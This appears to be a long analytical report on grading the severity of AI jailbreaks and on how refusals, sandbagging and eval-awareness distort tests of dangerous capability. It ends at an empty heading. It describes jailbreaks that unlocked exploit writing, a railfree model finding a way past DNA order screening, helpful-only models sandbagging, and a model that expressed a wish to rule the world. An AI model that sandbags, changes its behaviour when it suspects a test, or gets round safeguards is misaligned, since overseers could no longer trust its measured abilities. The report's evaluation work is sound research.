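|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
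| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing security updates | Allow, though some blocks happen by mistake |

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this zone a safety margin. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak may get the model to answer requests in the margin without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30th were of this kind.

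The exploit demonstration fits this description less well than the vulnerabilities do. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The bypass may therefore have elicited output that the classifiers were supposed to block, even if weaker models could produce it too.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories is also hard for a classifier to apply. A request to check a program for flaws can look the same whether the program contains a trivial mistake or one that only a top expert would notice, and the correct category depends partly on what other companies' models can do that month. A wide margin makes the classifier less likely to miss serious cases, but it inconveniences programmers with ordinary ones.

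### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Software security has had one for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws so that organisations know which to fix first. *Quantifying the Unruly*, by the security company 0DIN, had already proposed a similar system for AI that scores jailbreak methods on their severity, flexibility and real-world impact.

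Anthropic developed its July draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results.

Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available, including other AI models. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts' work, and misuse would have severe consequences. To account for the jailbreak tax, the scale lowers the score if the technique produces many wrong answers that only an expert could tell from the right ones, because the attacker then needs that expertise.

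Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential gets zero.

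If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Anthropic says other models could do everything the Amazon finding unlocked, so the finding that led to the suspension would apparently get this lowest rating. This result doesn't make the scale wrong, but the company whose product the government suspended wrote the rule behind it just after the suspension.

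Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it that month, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a large capability gain, because it opened a way into a huge number of systems that nobody was yet defending. A jailbreak that made a present-day model find the same flaw would give no gain and be rated zero, because every scanner already detects it.

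Assessors can raise the total but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, if the jailbreak is worse when combined with others, or if a single output is serious enough by itself. The last exception is necessary for cases like Log4Shell. A jailbreak that found only that flaw in 2021 would have scored zero for breadth, but the flaw alone could have done enormous damage.

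### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own framework, which also covers only cybersecurity. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and accept comments until December 21st. The Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

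The two systems are very similar, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the later one. They differ mainly in how they group and define the scores.

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope (together called severity) |
| How soon it becomes a real problem | Ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery (together called likelihood) |
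| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level help with severe consequences | 3: about as capable as the model without safeguards |
| No capability gain | Scoring stops and the finding is informational | Ordinary company policies and security ratings apply |

The Forum scores each of the four factors from 0 to 3. Scope gets a 3 if the technique works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Ease of deployment gets a 3 if a novice can use the technique with little effort to carry out an automated task, and a 0 if a skilled person has to guide the model throughout. Ease of discovery gets a 0 if finding the technique takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment.

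Capability gain matters most, because it limits how high or low the final rating can go. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero, since criminals already sell that service, but it could score higher if the model carries out the attack better than they can. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful.

The new definition of the top score makes the rating depend on a capability test. Raters can't judge whether a jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards unless they know how well it performs without them, so a company that has tested only the protected version can't apply the definition. If strong jailbreaks really do barely reduce the best models' performance, many such jailbreaks will qualify for a 3.

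### Objections to the scales

Both scales measure a jailbreak against tools that keep improving. This is sensible for deciding which report to deal with first, because blocking what everyone can already get achieves little. But readers may take a falling score to mean that the danger has fallen too. If next year's ordinary models can all find vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find today, a jailbreak that unlocks this ability will score zero, even though far more people will then be able to attack the same systems. Comparing each open-weight release only with earlier ones has the same weakness.

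Weak safeguards at one company can also lower the scores of jailbreaks found in other companies' models. If an attacker can easily jailbreak one model into helping with a cyberattack, getting the same help from a better-protected rival gives them little more. A low score for the second jailbreak reflects this accurately, but it also gives the rival less reason to fix its own fault. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model".

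Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object mainly that developers currently grade the jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules that outsiders can't read. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. They support a shared scale and want it to cover other catastrophic risks. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI and writes that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to act on them.

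Some reports are never graded. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company, now called SpaceXAI, excludes jailbreaks from its paid programme for reporting security flaws, as do Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Its programme for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons requires confidentiality even after it fixes the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, since the risks from such weapons are hardly smaller than those from cyberattacks.

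They want companies to publish their grading rules now and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Later, an independent organisation would receive reports, grade them consistently, alert every affected company and publish how long each took to respond. FAR.AI tests models for many developers and might gain work from this, but the conflict of interest they describe is real. The grader would still need to know what each model can do without its safeguards, and only the developer can readily provide a version without them to test.

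## How refusals distort capability scores

Testers often have to work with a version of a model that still refuses. When the model declines a question, the grader records a failure, just as it would for a wrong answer. Suppose two models take a virology test of 100 questions. The first can answer 80 correctly, but it declines 40 questions, including 32 of those 80, and scores 48%. The second can answer only 60 correctly, but it never refuses, so it scores higher, at 60%.

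### How wrong the score can be

Let s be the share of questions the model answers correctly and r the share it refuses. If it could have answered none of the refused questions, its capability on the test is s. If it could have answered all of them, its capability is s + r. The true figure lies somewhere between:

s ≤ capability ≤ s + r

The exact figure is s + q × r, where q is the share of the refused questions that the model would have got right. The test gives no information about q. One way round this is to suppose that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on those it attempted, where its accuracy was s / (1 − r). The sum then simplifies to

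estimated capability = s / (1 − r)

For the cautious model above, this gives 0.48 / 0.60, or 80%. The estimate is right because the model would have answered the refused questions with the same 80% accuracy.

Real models refuse questions that seem dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the others. The estimate is too high if the dangerous questions concern obscure laboratory skills, and too low if they concern well-known facts about notorious poisons. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did about as well on the questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused, which supports the estimate, but only for one small model. The refused questions are also likely to be the ones testers care about most, so a high refusal rate can leave them with a score that is precise only for the harmless questions.

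### GPT-5.4's biology score

OpenAI has a test of tacit knowledge in biology, the kind people pick up from laboratory work or from colleagues. Its 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions have four options each and cover every stage of creating a biological threat. The threshold is 80%, the score human experts get when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.4 scored 65%, or 83.8% if refusals are counted as correct. The 18.8-point difference is the share of questions that the model declined or did not fully answer. How capable the model appears therefore depends on how the scorer counts those questions.

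| Treatment of refused questions | GPT-5.4's score | Compared with the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 65% | Below |
| Count them as random guesses among four options | About 70% | Below |
| Leave them out, s / (1 − r) | About 80% | Level |
| Count them as correct | 83.8% | Above |

To reach the threshold, GPT-5.4 would have needed to get about 80% of the refused questions right, which is also its accuracy on the questions it answered. The test therefore can't show whether the model was above or below the threshold. This would have been hard to tell even without refusals, because the standard error of a score near 80% on 60 questions is about 5 percentage points.

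The card that OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 is consistent with these figures. GPT-5.4 and two earlier models score above 80% when refusals count as successes and below 80% when they don't. OpenAI describes scores in the card that "exclude refusals", which could mean either counting refusals as wrong or leaving them out of the calculation. GPT-5.4's score differs by 15 points between the two readings. OpenAI probably means the first, since it says it reports original scores alongside adjusted ones.

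Mixing the two kinds of score can also exaggerate progress between models. OpenAI notes that the chart in the GPT-5.6 card shows GPT-5.4's unadjusted result, which is 65%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the best of the new models on this test, scored 84.1% with refusals counted as correct. The difference looks like a gain of 19 points, but it is only 0.3 points when both models are scored the same way.

Counting refusals as correct makes the adjusted score 100% minus the share of wrong answers, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. A model's score can therefore rise just because it has become more cautious. Terra's adjusted score of 84.1% is lower than GPT-5.5's, and OpenAI thinks this may be due to noise or to the test having become too easy. A drop in refusals could also have caused it, since any question that GPT-5.5 declined and Terra got wrong would lower the score.

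The adjusted score errs on the side of caution, so it is still a sensible basis for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but it is much less useful for tracking whether models are improving. By the adjusted score, GPT-5.6 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, and the company treated all three models as High.

OpenAI describes this adjustment for only one of its biology tests, the one on tacit knowledge. On another, which asks for short written answers about mistakes in laboratory procedures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on 108 questions, below the threshold of 54%. If Sol refused at least twelve of those questions, it might have reached the threshold by answering them. The procedures are common published ones, so Sol may not have refused any, but readers need the number of refusals to know.

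### Answers that leave out the useful part

Refusals are fairly easy to count when a model either answers or declines, but many newer models do something in between. OpenAI trained all its GPT-5 models to give what it calls safe completions, which answer the harmless part of a request and withhold the rest. In the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI groups safe completions that don't fully answer the question with refusals.

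Withholding is harder to detect on an open-ended test than on a multiple-choice test, where the answer letter would be missing. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested the model before its release, and in long conversations the model answered high-risk questions with short, general advice instead of practical detail. Someone who knew only the textbook account of a virus would give much the same answer, so a grader may not be able to tell from the answer alone whether the model lacked the detail or withheld it.

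Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 open questions fully, 20 in general terms that earn half marks, and 30 wrongly. It scores 60%. If it was withholding detail in all 20 general answers, its capability could be as high as 70%. A grader who gave no credit for general answers would report 50%, but the upper limit would still be 70%. Testers can narrow the range by asking harmless questions that need the same level of detail. If the model explains precisely why a harmless virus won't grow but is vague about a dangerous one, it is probably withholding.

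Partial answers lose more marks under all-or-nothing marking. OpenAI's virology test gives credit only if the model selects every true statement and no false ones, so a model that declined to judge one statement would get no credit for the question, even if it judged all the others correctly.

### Refusals partway through a task

In an agentic test, the model works through many steps with tools, and one refusal can end the run. SecureBio ran into this problem when it gave GPT-5.5 an agentic biology test called ABLE. After a correction for refusals, the model did about as well as other leading models, but its frequent refusals limited the analysis. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the refusal rate or the correction method.

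Even a low refusal rate can substantially reduce a model's score on a task with many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps. At each step, the model refuses 5% of the time, and when it tries, it succeeds 95% of the time. Any refusal or mistake ends the run. Without refusals, the model would finish 0.95^10, or about 60%, of its runs. With them, it finishes (0.95 × 0.95)^10, or about 36%. About 33% of runs end in a refusal and 31% in a mistake.

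The true figure of 60% is within the range from s to s + r, which is 36% to 69%. But leaving out the refused runs, by calculating s / (1 − r), gives only 53%. A run that fails at the second step can't be refused at the eighth, so this method leaves out too many of the runs that were likely to succeed. A better estimate uses the success rate at each step, which requires a record of where and why every run stopped.

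Testers also can't correct capability scores using the refusal rate from ordinary conversation, because models often refuse less when they can act. Rodríguez and colleagues found that this change even reversed how some models ranked by refusal rate. In conversation, Qwen3-32B refused 96.8% of harmful requests and Ministral-3-8B refused 72.5%. When the researchers gave the models tools and told them to act, Qwen3-32B refused 29.5% and Ministral-3-8B refused 45.4%.

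### Models that can't, and models that won't

A model may also write "I can't help with that" because it lacks the ability, such as when it has no tool for running a program or opening a file. Bowen and colleagues define a refusal as an uninformative response, which would include such cases. If a tester counts them as refusals and then counts refusals as correct, the model gets credit for tasks it couldn't have done. The opposite error, underestimating the model's ability, is harder to notice because a model that deliberately gives wrong answers appears ignorant and isn't counted as refusing.

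The same uncertainty affects tests that appear to have used unrestricted models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes some cybersecurity tests of Meta's Llama 3 models as "without guardrails". Bowen and colleagues criticised Meta for this description because the models still refused. The Meta team mostly used "guardrails" to mean separate filters such as Llama Guard 3, so the phrase was accurate in that sense. But the models kept their trained refusals, and a reader could easily have assumed they were unrestricted. The criticised passage is in a part of the paper that also tests whether models comply with malicious requests, and refusals are a valid result in those tests.

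For one capability test, Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 so that safety training would not affect the result. The models tried to persuade simulated victims to open malicious attachments or reveal secrets. On a five-point scale, human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The paper doesn't mention helpful-only versions of the other models. If those models sometimes refused, their scores are too low, and Llama may have been further behind GPT-4 Turbo than it appears. That would strengthen Meta's conclusion that Llama added little risk to what was already available.

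Another test by Wan and colleagues is harder to interpret because their description doesn't state whether the model, Llama 3 405B, was helpful-only or how often it refused. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on a hacking exercise without the model and an hour on a similar one with it. Beginners completed 22% more stages with the model and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. One participant found the model good at weighing up possible next steps but poor at naming specific exploits to try. Llama may have been unable to identify exploits that would work, but a model that could identify them and withheld them would have given the same impression.

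### How refusal tests go wrong

Refusal tests have measurement problems too. The simplest way to grade one is to have a program search each reply for words that typically signal refusal or compliance. This might work on models like the two that Qi and colleagues studied, which nearly always refused with a stock phrase. It fails when a model apologises and then helps, or gives a useless general answer without apologising. Winninger writes that looking for words such as "I" or "Sure" does not work, and that results are hard to compare because most papers rely on such shortcuts. People also find some replies hard to grade. In Winninger's example, a model asked how to make a bomb gave an answer with soap as the main ingredient, so it did not refuse but gave no dangerous help.

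The choice of requests can change the result even more. Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, and the models refused almost none. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in open-ended form, and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with only 10% to 15% of these, and GPT-4o with 50%. The subject matter was the same, so the increase in refusals came from the format and the filter. The two OpenAI models had similar chemistry scores, between 70% and 75%, so we can't infer from their very different compliance rates which of them knew more.

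A test of only harmful requests gives high scores to models that refuse too much. The first version of Meta's cybersecurity suite tested whether models would help with known kinds of attack, and a model that refused every security question would have scored perfectly on those requests. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) added legitimate requests that sound suspicious and measured how often models refused them.

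One of OpenAI's main refusal tests uses conversations in which its existing models responded poorly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The test may also make a new model look better than it is, because it draws on earlier models' mistakes and misses those that only the new model makes. For a more realistic figure, OpenAI takes past conversations with GPT-5.5 and has the new model write a new final reply to each. Using this method, it estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy. An automated grader labels the replies, and OpenAI cautions that the labels may be imprecise for behaviour this rare.

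### When the model suspects a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that the user may be testing them, and what they think the test is for seems to matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Zhuang and Aranguri collected 500 replies to each of the 55 harmful requests from a larger safety test that most often made the model mention being tested. Another model sorted the replies by whether Qwen had suspected a test of its abilities, such as following instructions, or a test of its limits.

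Qwen complied 57.3% of the time when it interpreted a request as a test of its abilities, but only 25.2% of the time when it interpreted the request as a test of its limits. The gap is 32.1 points (95% confidence interval: 20.4 to 42.0). The researchers compared replies to the same requests, so the gap is not just due to some requests being more harmful than others.

However, Qwen refused more often when it suspected a capability test (42.6% of replies) than when it mentioned no test (34.7%). A refusal test that the model recognises may therefore overstate how often it would refuse in ordinary use, especially if the test looks like a safety test. Refusals may also still hide some of the model's answers on a capability test, even when it recognises the test.

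The suspicion arose in the model's own reasoning, and Zhuang and Aranguri did not test what happens when a user labels a request as a capability test. They inserted sentences about being tested into Qwen's reasoning to see whether its behaviour changed, but the paper reports opposite effects in its results and discussion. The observed gap is more dependable, but it comes from one model and from requests chosen because they aroused suspicion.

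Replaying real conversations may reduce the problem. Across a set of tests, OpenAI found that Sol showed more signs than GPT-5.5 of reasoning about how it was being tested or graded. These signs were very rare when Sol continued past conversations with real users. This method helps estimate refusals in everyday use, but few everyday conversations would show whether a model could help make a weapon.

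### What a report needs to state

A capability score is interpretable only if the report counts correct, wrong, refused and partial answers separately. For example, if a report states that a model answered 39 of 60 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, refused 8 and gave partial answers to 3, readers can work out that its capability on the test was between 65% and 83%. For an agentic test, they also need to know at which step the model refused.

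The report should identify the model version and list the safeguards that were active. "Without guardrails" is too vague, because it could describe a model with its filters off or one that never refuses. Readers could tell the difference if the report included the refusal rate measured on the test itself. The report should also explain how graders distinguished refusals from a lack of ability, and who or what did the grading.

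To interpret a refusal rate, readers need to know how the testers chose the requests, whether the model could use tools, and how often it refused harmless requests on similar subjects. Any indication in the model's reasoning that a request might be a test is also worth reporting.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of these details private, since a list of the questions a model answers well could help an attacker. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a company should at least publish whether the model crossed each capability threshold, and give the full results to a government body in confidence. The company also has to publish the scoring rule, because the rule can change the result. On the tacit-knowledge test, a company could have truthfully reported either that GPT-5.4 crossed the threshold or that it did not, depending on the scoring rule.

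## Measuring capability with refusals out of the way

Careful scoring can only narrow the range in which a model's capability lies. Testers learn more if the model answers the questions and has the tools and time to perform as well as it can.

### Filters off, refusals still on

A developer can easily switch off its content filters for a trusted tester. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with the filters off for about a week in April 2026. The model still had its trained refusals, but they hardly affected the knowledge tests. It refused none of the questions on virology or common laboratory methods, 0.1% of those on especially dangerous human viruses, and 4.9% of those on very rare specialist knowledge.

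The refusals mattered much more when the model had to carry out tasks. The model fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at a task that involved getting past the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. It also refused often on most of the nine protein-design tasks in ABLE, the agentic test whose results SecureBio had to correct for refusals.

SecureBio made that correction by excluding every run in which the model stated a refusal. But the model sometimes did part of the work after refusing. On one ABLE task, it refused in every run but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. The correction left no runs to score for that task, even though the model had shown some ability.

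Three SecureBio specialists also spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions. Two of the specialists could not find the limits of the models' knowledge in their own areas of virology because the models refused so often.

### Versions that don't refuse

A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving refusals out of its post-training, or by training a finished model to stop refusing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o made the first way, without the safety training that teaches refusal.

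Testing without refusals is most clearly useful when the model turns out to be weak. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The ordinary model refused, so the testers learned nothing about its ability. The helpful-only version performed well below the level needed for an autonomous campaign, which gave Anthropic evidence that the model's ability was limited.

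Developers use different terms for the versions they test. OpenAI gave outside testers a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* treats "railfree" as another name for helpful-only. Anthropic reports what Claude Opus 4.8 could do in cybersecurity "when operating without safeguards", and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives a result for Sol "without production safeguards". The last two phrases could each describe a model that still refuses, as could Meta's "without guardrails".

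Evaluators also can't tell from a product's name whether the model will refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, like their predecessors, as one model with two levels of safeguards. A customer with access to the less restricted version may still encounter refusals.

Developers may also test several versions of a model during its training. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested partly trained versions, helpful-only versions and the final model. To check that the models were trying, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for refusals, deliberate errors and half-hearted help in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, according to the company's account quoted in thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*. Every developer could run this check with little effort. It would probably miss some deliberate errors, since the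 false answers in the research on strategic dishonesty fooled every monitor that read only the text.

### SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio received both the version of Sol that OpenAI expected to launch and a railfree version, with the biology filters off. The table shows the results of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, alongside those for the GPT-5.5 version it tested in April.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol, best reported |
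|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, especially failed experiments | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on viruses of high concern | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | Knowledge held by a handful of specialists | 53.2% | 68.3% |

Sol scored higher than any human specialist who had taken these tests. The launch version also beat every model SecureBio had tested before, except on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The figures for Sol come from OpenAI, which reports the strongest configuration for each test, so they don't show how much removing refusals changed the scores.

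The 15-point jump on World-Class Bio is probably an overestimate. GPT-5.5 scores 59.7% in OpenAI's comparison, which makes the gain about 9 points. The April version refused too few questions to explain the difference, so something else must have changed, such as the model or the tools around it.

The effect of refusals varied widely among tasks that a model had to carry out. In ReproBAIT, a model has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The launch version recovered 82% of the tools' original performance and the railfree version 85%. But the launch version refused outright to try to evade DNA screening, as did other leading models with their safeguards on. The railfree version set a new record on that task, and on most attempts it found a method that gets past one commercial screening system, though the method was already known and would be inconvenient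 to use.

So a test of the launch version would have measured the less worrying skill quite accurately but missed the more worrying one completely. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in ABLE, where Sol did better than any other model on every task it attempted but refused the highest-level planning.

SecureBio's specialists also tested the railfree version manually. They found that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human judgement. According to OpenAI's summary, they concluded overall that it provided substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

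SecureBio also ran a refusal test after the limited release in June. Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Sol did much better on OpenAI's own refusal test, but that test used different prompts, and SecureBio may differ from OpenAI on which requests count as unsafe.

OpenAI still had to correct for refusals in its test of tacit knowledge, so at least some of the results came from model versions that refused. Running the same 60 questions on a railfree version would have removed most of the doubt about how to score them.

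### Harmless questions that need the same skills

A tester can avoid many refusals, and some of the danger, by using a harmless task that depends on similar skills. OpenAI uses several such proxies to judge whether its models could help an expert design a new pathogen. One uses AAV, a virus that scientists use to deliver gene therapies. OpenAI gives the model 5,000 variants of the virus's outer shell to learn from, and the model predicts how well another 1,000 will assemble. OpenAI scores the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

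Sol scored 0.529 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, both below OpenAI's threshold for concern of 0.600. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scored 0.288. In another test, the model has to pick the one protein out of five that binds to a target. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and Sol scored below OpenAI's threshold of 30%.

These tests have right answers from laboratory experiments, and models are unlikely to refuse them. But they can't show how closely skill at the harmless task tracks skill at the dangerous one. If a developer has removed hazardous biology from the training data, a model may do well on the harmless task and badly on the dangerous one. A model could also do worse on the harmless task, for example if it had learned a lot about a few notorious viruses and less about AAV. OpenAI chose the 30% threshold with the help of a survey of 20 experts and calls all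 these thresholds indicative, so a score just below one is weak evidence of safety.

Models sometimes refuse harmless questions. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, yet SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions. On the questions it answered, Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5.

### Getting the best out of a model

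A model that doesn't refuse can still score far below its ability. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) collected examples from companies' own tests. Meta reported weak results on some cybersecurity tests. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, whereas the testing organisation METR had got 0.51. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

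Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how large the error usually is. They also concern old models. But none of the gaps came from refusals, so a helpful-only version of the model would not have closed them.

Giving the model tools is often the simplest improvement. A model may fail a question that requires a long calculation when it could answer the same question by running a few lines of code. Testers also adjust the harness, the software that passes the model's instructions to its tools and returns the results. A poor harness may reject an answer because of its format or let the model stop too early, and a real attacker could fix both problems.

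More time and more attempts also raise scores. When Google DeepMind recalculated its result on a test of AI research to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. OpenAI summarises recent tests of Sol by the security company Irregular. On 11 long cybersecurity challenges, Sol succeeded in 28% of attempts on average but solved seven of the challenges at least once. If Irregular ran each challenge equally often, Sol succeeded in about 44% of its attempts at those seven.

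Scoring a model by whether any of several attempts succeeds makes sense when an attacker can quickly tell which attempts worked, as someone breaking into a computer usually can. The average quality of a single answer matters more for advice about a virus, because mistakes in it take much longer to discover.

Fine-tuning goes further than better prompts or tools because the tester trains the model on the task itself, as OpenAI did in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. This requires good training examples and access to the model's parameters or to a training service. Outside testers of closed models often have neither, so the developer has to do the fine-tuning.

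### Tests on models with a hidden ability

Testers usually can't check whether their elicitation succeeded, because they don't know how capable the model really is. Researchers have addressed this problem by deliberately hiding a known ability in a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

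Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples often fully recovered the password-locked capability. So few examples could hardly have taught the skill from scratch, so the training must have restored an ability the model already had. Fine-tuning on one skill could also unlock others, even those locked behind different passwords. When the researchers had no examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked.

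Fine-tuning became unreliable without good examples, and this could become a serious limitation as models improve. If a model knows more about a subject than any available expert, nobody can write examples that show its full ability, and graders may not recognise its best answers.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid abilities more thoroughly, with a method based on circuit breaking. Better prompts could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering the model's internal activations could not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from models locked this way.

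A tester who used only prompts would therefore have got the right result on the multiple-choice questions but seriously underestimated the same kind of model on the code. Both papers favour fine-tuning where testers can use it. But the researchers added the locks by fine-tuning finished models, and further training may undo such a lock more easily than it would bring out an ability hidden for some other reason.

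### How helpful-only training changes a model

A helpful-only model is a useful stand-in for the ordinary model if it differs only in not refusing. In 2026, researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes tested whether this holds for helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested Jinx-32B, a helpful-only version of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and a copy of Qwen3.5 without its refusal direction.

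Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often declined harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. When the researchers asked Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 about harmful answers the models had just given, both frequently expressed regret. A model that keeps some of its earlier behavior may also answer a dangerous question less fully than it could, without visibly refusing.

The clearest numbers are on political censorship. Qwen models learn in training to avoid subjects that are sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers asked the models about these subjects and counted both refusals and answers that took the party's line. The table shows the results when the models could reason before answering.

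| Model | Refused | Took the party's line | Total censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, ordinary | 21.0% | 72.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.5, refusal direction removed | 0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Jinx-32B | 5.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the refusal direction from Qwen3.5 stopped all its refusals but didn't make it more informative. A tester who checked only for refusals might have concluded that nothing was restricting the model's answers. If training had distorted a model's answers about viruses in the same way, a capability test would count them as mistakes.

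More alarmingly, Jinx sometimes said it wanted to rule the world and advised users to do dangerous or criminal things. This is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour well outside its subject. Sonnet 4 showed it much more rarely, usually by saying it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could be more helpful. Most of the models also went along with delusions that users described.

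That last habit could affect the results of a capability test. If a question contains a false assumption about why an experiment failed, an overly agreeable model may accept it and give a worse answer than the ordinary model would.

Helpful-only Opus 4.5 also sandbagged more than the ordinary version, deliberately performing below its ability. The researchers gave both models simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the situation as a test and ignored the incentive. The helpful-only version put the goal first and got more answers wrong. Capability tests don't normally give models a reason to fail, so this may seldom matter in practice, but testers use helpful-only models because they expect those models to try.

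When the researchers made their own helpful-only models, training them only to comply produced many of the same faults. Models also trained on a written description of how a helpful-only assistant should behave showed less misalignment and less regret. They still agreed with deluded users, however, and one version of the method increased sandbagging, occasionally even when the researchers had given the model no goal.

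The faults also differ greatly between developers' models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports a misalignment score of 7% for helpful-only GPT-4o. The bad answers fell in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the researchers found no general misalignment. A developer therefore needs to check each helpful-only version separately, and can do so by comparing it with the ordinary model on difficult but harmless questions, which neither should refuse. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse, its training has probably reduced its abilities as well as its refusals, and its scores on dangerous questions are likely to be too low.

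### Why the score is still a lower bound

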